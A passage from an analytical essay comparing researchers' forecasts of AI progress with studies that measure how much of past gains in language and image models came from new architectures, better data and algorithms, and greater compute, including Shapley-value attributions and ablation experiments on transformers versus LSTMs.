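| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

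These people were not a sample of the field. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, far earlier than AI Impacts' respondents did. Those who gave 2030 or earlier were no more accurate than those who gave later dates, so expecting rapid progress does not seem to explain the group's accuracy. Perhaps the group did well because predicting a known benchmark one year ahead mostly means extending a trend.

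### Why slow forecasts say little about architecture

Researchers who underestimated the speed of progress may still have been right about its causes. Suppose two people in 2023 expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2050. One thought it would take a new architecture that nobody would find for decades. The other thought a transformer would be enough, but that nobody would pay for the necessary compute before then. The events of 2026 prove both dates wrong but don't show whose theory was better.

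It is hard to decide between them because so much has changed since 2023. Developers bought far more compute, but they also used much more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. They may also have changed their architectures without disclosing it. People can count the new training methods either as the missing ingredient or as old techniques scaled up, and the NLP survey's statement about scaling has the same ambiguity.

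Given the forecasts, anyone who was confident both that hard mathematics required a new architecture and that Claude is still essentially a transformer has to give up at least one of those beliefs. People who expected hard mathematics to require a different kind of training or data can keep that view and still believe that Claude is essentially a transformer.

Comparing forecasts with several outcomes could show whether researchers undervalue scale or new methods. Those who undervalue scale should be most surprised by gains from training a larger model with the same method, while those who undervalue new methods should be most surprised by gains made without extra compute. Surveys could ask for separate forecasts of these gains, but the questions about benchmarks and mathematics cover only the combined effect of scale and new methods.

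### Why these cases give no error rate

Famous mistakes are a biased sample of a field's opinions. Suppose researchers have held 100 firm majority views, 10 of which were wrong. If people still talk about eight of the mistakes and only two of the 90 correct views, then 80% of the remembered views are wrong, although the true error rate is 10%. Historians of AI have more reason to describe how vision researchers rejected neural networks than to list the many architectures that most researchers ignored and that really were no better.

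Scepticism about fashionable ideas often looks sensible for years. In the late 1980s the vision researcher Tomaso Poggio joked that a virus infected brain scientists with uncritical enthusiasm every 20 years, and that its latest forms were perceptrons and then neural networks. He seemed to have a point for more than two decades, so whether his view counts as an error depends on when someone judges it.

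A second bias runs in the opposite direction, because a mistake becomes well known only after someone corrects it. If researchers have wrongly dismissed an architecture that needs a kind of chip nobody has built, their decision still looks correct, and no history of the field will mention it. This bias may matter more for architecture than for scale, because anyone with enough money can test a larger transformer, while a new design may need its own software and hardware before researchers can test it fairly.

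Measuring how often the field's majority view was wrong would require a list of majority views recorded before the answers were known. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 could provide part of that list, and anyone could score the statements whose outcomes have since become clear. Many of its other statements, including the one about scaling, would still be impossible to score.

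## Measured contributions of architecture and scale

Researchers have also tried to measure what produced past gains, which provides a check on some of the survey answers. They attribute most of the progress in language models and roughly half of the progress in image recognition to scaling. But architecture and scale increase each other's effects, so the split depends partly on how researchers divide the combined gains. Most studies also measure algorithmic progress as a whole, so their results don't show how much of it came from architecture.

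### Dividing the credit

Suppose a laboratory tests an old design and a new one, each with a small and a large amount of compute, and gets these invented scores.

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0 | 40 |
| New design | 10 | 80 |

The new architecture with more compute scores 80 points higher than the old one with less. If the laboratory changes the architecture first, that change adds 10 points and the extra compute adds 70. If it adds the compute first, each change adds 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each change's contribution over every possible order, which gives 25 points to architecture and 55 to scale.

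The design alone adds 10 points and the compute alone adds 40. The other 30 appear only when the laboratory has both, and the Shapley value splits them evenly. This even split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that 15 of those points came from the design. If the new design had scored 50 with much compute, there would be no extra points to split, and each change would contribute the same amount whichever was made first.

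These numbers also show how the losses in AI Impacts' survey could add up to more than 100%. The laboratory would lose 40 of its 80 points (50%) without the new design, and 70 (88%) without the extra compute.

### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, built on an existing dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet. They fitted a formula in which a model's accuracy depends on its "effective" compute and "effective" data. Each of these grows with the actual amount and with the year of publication, so a 2020 model can get more out of the same compute than a 2012 one. They counted as algorithmic progress any gain associated with the year after accounting for compute and data. This includes new architectures, better training methods and anything else that improved over time.

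"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" uses Shapley values to divide credit for accuracy gains on ImageNet. Between pairs of well-known models, it attributes 25–70% of the gain to algorithms, 30–55% to compute, and the rest to more data. It concludes that algorithms and compute were about equally important overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more later. It also estimates that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

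The rate also depends on the target accuracy. By their formula, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% and under one month for 88%. An old design might need enormous compute to reach very high accuracy, if it can reach it at all, so a harder target makes newer methods look better.

### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using their prediction error on three standard collections of text. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each training token become more valuable every year:

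effective N = N × e^(g × years)
effective D = D × e^(h × years)

The fitted growth rates g and h imply that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table compares some of the Shapley shares from the two studies and groups compute, model size and data under scaling.

| Improvement | Subject | Algorithms | Scaling |
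|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50, a residual network | Images | 65% | 35% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a large vision transformer | Images | 42% | 58% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | Language | 41% | 59% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | Language | 21% | 79% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | Language | 19% | 81% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | Language | 7% | 93% |

Across all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains in language modelling to scaling. They attribute only 21% of the gain from an LSTM to a transformer to algorithms, although this is the best-known change of architecture in the field. The share is low because their formula estimates algorithmic progress from the year each model appeared, not from its design, so the transformer is credited with two years of average progress, and because the 2018 model was also much larger.

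Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a second formula with a separate term for transformers. They estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. The rest could come from smaller changes of architecture, better training methods or better data. Their method can't distinguish a model that uses its data more efficiently from one trained on better text.

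If the halving had continued steadily from 2014 to 2023, new methods would have had the same effect as about 22,000 times as much compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 literally, since they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and more compute at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho also concedes Parker Whitfill's point that the formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Correcting this could make the annual rate as much as nine times slower.

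### Removing one innovation at a time

An experiment can avoid many of these problems because the researchers decide what changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations made up the 22,000. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

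Most of the effects were small. SwiGLU, a newer rule for each unit's output, brought a 1.17-fold improvement, and a newer way of encoding each token's position brought a 1.44-fold improvement. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Among the changes to the transformer's design, moving the normalization step before each layer's main operation had the largest effect, a factor of 1.87.

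The components' combined effect was also smaller than their individual effects suggested. Multiplying the individual effects gives a prediction that a modern transformer should be about 3.5 times as efficient as one with the original components. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in the car it was built for. Testing components one by one can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed.

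The difference between a modern transformer and an LSTM was a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies for what they hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying the four factors gives about 76, far short of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

They attribute most of the gap to innovations that are worth more at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers in many sizes and fitted a curve to each family. Every tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only about 14% of the LSTM's. A transformer with the original components improved almost as fast as one with the later refinements.

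The table uses their published curves to calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a modern transformer.

| Transformer's compute | Compute an equally good LSTM would need | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

The last row uses the amount of compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier for 2023. (The largest models already used far more; Ho and colleagues put the frontier at about 10²⁵ operations.) Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain there at 3,360, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding in the published curves. They split this gain into factors of 352 for replacing the LSTM with a transformer, 3.7 for Chinchilla-style training, which balances model size and data, and about 2.6 for everything else they tested. On a logarithmic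 scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla-style training together account for 88%.

The factor of 3.7 for balanced training depends partly on how the total gain is divided. In the experiments, the LSTMs and the transformers both trained on 40 tokens per parameter, enough data for each, so the measured gap between them, a factor of about 1,300 at the 2023 scale, already assumes balanced training. Gundlach and colleagues split this gap in two by adding a hypothetical middle step, a transformer trained in the proportions that the 2020 scaling laws recommended. Without that step, one could credit the whole factor of 1,300 to architecture.

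The hypothetical transformer also has more parameters relative to its training data than real ones did. For GPT-3's compute, the 2020 formula recommends about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Correcting the formula therefore helped less in practice than the comparison implies.

### How far the curves stretch

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Applying the result to 2023 means extending the transformer's curve by a factor of about 65,000 and the LSTM's by a factor of more than 400 million, from about 10¹⁷ operations, the most any LSTM in the study used, to more than 10²⁵. Nobody knows whether the LSTM would have kept improving at the same rate, improved faster or stopped improving.

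Small errors in the slopes therefore change the total gain a lot. The total for 2023 would be 485 instead of 3,360 if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and reports that the study's first version implied a gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ operations. The revised curves imply about 8,000. The revised paper also gives two different totals, 6,930 in the abstract and 3,360 in the main text.

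The experiments may also have been unfair to either LSTMs or transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that more careful tuning might make LSTMs scale better. But the networks in the experiments processed only 128 tokens at a time, and recurrent networks such as LSTMs may do relatively worse on longer texts.

It seems safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grew with compute in the range they tested, but its size at the frontier is much less certain. The two language studies give very different estimates at 10²² operations. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 6.6, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at several hundred. Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so their formula could not capture a steeper decline in loss with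 compute.

### Why both camps can cite it

Gundlach and colleagues found that one change of design contributed more than everything else researchers invented in a decade, and that the many small refinements after it added little. They suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. The result appeals to people who believe that architecture drives progress.

Believers in scale can reply that at 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations in the experiment were worth only a factor of 6 to 8. The transformer became so valuable because developers gave it more compute. Some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may even come from growth in compute. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year even without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary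 transformer stays at a factor of 2.

The calculation from the invented example can also be applied to real networks, such as the change from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations to a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². On a logarithmic scale, the new design gets about 7% of the credit if the design changes before the scale and 33% if it changes after, for a Shapley share of about 20%. These percentages depend on the same long extrapolation, but the gap between them shows how much the order matters.

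### Better data or better models

Unlike the two language studies, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured data quality directly. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. A recipe included the architecture, the rule for adjusting parameters and other training choices. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because prediction errors on different collections of text aren't comparable.

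At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Architecture accounted for only part of the 3.7. But the recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, both transformers, so this comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change.

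Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But using the 2025 data and recipe together gave a gain of about 57% a year, or 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate factors (12.0 × 3.7). As with the components of the transformer, combining the results of separate tests would overstate the total.

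They also doubt that the balance is the same for large models. A small network has little room for useless text, so careful filtering helps it more. And many model improvements are valuable because they keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't show. Still, their result fits Millidge's (2025) argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge does see architecture becoming more important again, citing DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a variant of standard attention.

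### Testing architectures side by side

Researchers who propose a new design usually test it in their own software with their own settings, where it may have an advantage. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in the same software, with the same training. Most brought no improvement. The models had about 220 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether larger ones would benefit.

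*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer modifications, at 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. It measures how much results vary by chance by training the same model several times from different random starting points, and it corrects for some of the 20 changes looking good by luck. Only two improvements at 1.2 billion parameters survived the correction, and one of them failed at 3 billion, where training broke down in all three attempts.

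These studies are good evidence that a typical published improvement to the transformer helps little. They are weaker evidence about architecture in general, because they cover changes to the transformer and not replacements for it. They may also miss changes that save memory, help mainly with long texts or help only in much larger models.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared a more varied set of ten architectures, including mixture-of-experts transformers, convolutional networks and networks without attention. They found that the best one could change with scale. The design that performs best in small models may therefore be the wrong choice for a large one, and a design that does poorly at small scale may be worth testing again at a larger scale.

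The 1.5- to 2-fold gain from the Allen Institute for AI's hybrid is large for these comparisons, but it does not clearly grow with scale. A constant twofold gain would be useful at any budget, but it would not be an advance comparable to the transformer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

### What it took to invent them

Inventing an architecture has often required little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. The innovations include changes to architecture, data, training methods and software efficiency. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight GPUs. Training Olmo 3 7B took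 about 6,000 times as many operations.

About half of the innovations could have been developed with only the compute that trained GPT-2, or with eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. But among the others, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the price of computing fell.

These figures understate how much compute the research used, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. That leaves out failed ideas, earlier research and later tests at larger scale. However, the figures aren't minimum requirements, since researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments.

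The later tests may be the expensive part. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The transformer, by contrast, seems to have had a modest advantage in small models and perhaps an enormous one in large models. A university group can probably still invent such an architecture, but may be unable to show how good it is.

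### Falling prices

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of running AI models at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes an example in which OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of the questions on a hard science test correctly in January 2025, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

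A better architecture can lower this cost, but so can cheaper chips, faster software, better training data, a price war or a model that reaches the answer with less written reasoning. Developers can also lower it without changing their method, by training a smaller model with more compute. The scaling formula with the corrected constants predicts the same loss for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens as for one with 5 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens. The smaller model takes about a quarter more compute to train but costs roughly half as much per token to run.

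*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove some of these other causes by looking only at open models, which many companies can offer, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That figure still combines architecture with better data and training. The rate also varies by benchmark. One earlier study that *The Price of Progress* cites found a fall of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

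### How the survey answers compare

The measurements for language models support the view, common among CSET's and AI Impacts' respondents, that scale contributed most to past progress. The case is weaker for image recognition, which accounted for much of the progress in the decade that CSET asked about in 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms were about as important as compute for image recognition, but only about half as many of CSET's respondents strongly agreed that algorithms were important as strongly agreed that compute was. Respondents rated the two separately, so their answers don't directly contradict equal importance, but they seem to have given algorithms too little credit for progress in image recognition.

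CSET's respondents also rated data as more important than algorithms to progress over the past decade, and Patel and Han's experiment partly supports this. Ho and colleagues would count much of the same improvement as algorithmic progress. Some of the apparent disagreement between surveys and measurements therefore comes from differences in how they classify data quality.

AI Impacts' respondents look right that the inputs depend on each other, as their answers implied. In both years, they also expected a larger loss from less hardware progress than from less algorithmic progress, which is harder to defend. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute and better methods together were worth a 22-billion-fold increase. With the same budgets, the hardware cut that respondents imagined would have left a quarter of that, which is only about 6% less on a logarithmic scale. Halving algorithmic progress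 on that scale would have reduced its contribution from a factor of 22,000 to about 150, and the total by 21%.

Respondents may not have been thinking on a logarithmic scale. If a model needs a certain amount of compute to be useful at all, a small shortfall could prevent a lot of progress. But the calculation suggests that many respondents credited cheaper chips with gains that came from developers buying far more chips.

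In the NLP survey, more than a third of respondents who took a side agreed that most architecture research was on the wrong track. The side-by-side tests support that view if "on the wrong track" means producing changes that don't help in other settings.

These results cannot show whether scaling will be enough for AGI, because measurements of past gains would not reveal a missing ingredient. They do bear on CSET's forecast for the next decade, in which far more respondents strongly agreed about algorithms than about compute. If the most valuable methods need ever larger training runs to produce their gains, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Better algorithms could then replace compute as the driver of progress only if researchers find methods that bring large gains without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that the transformer was not such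 a method.
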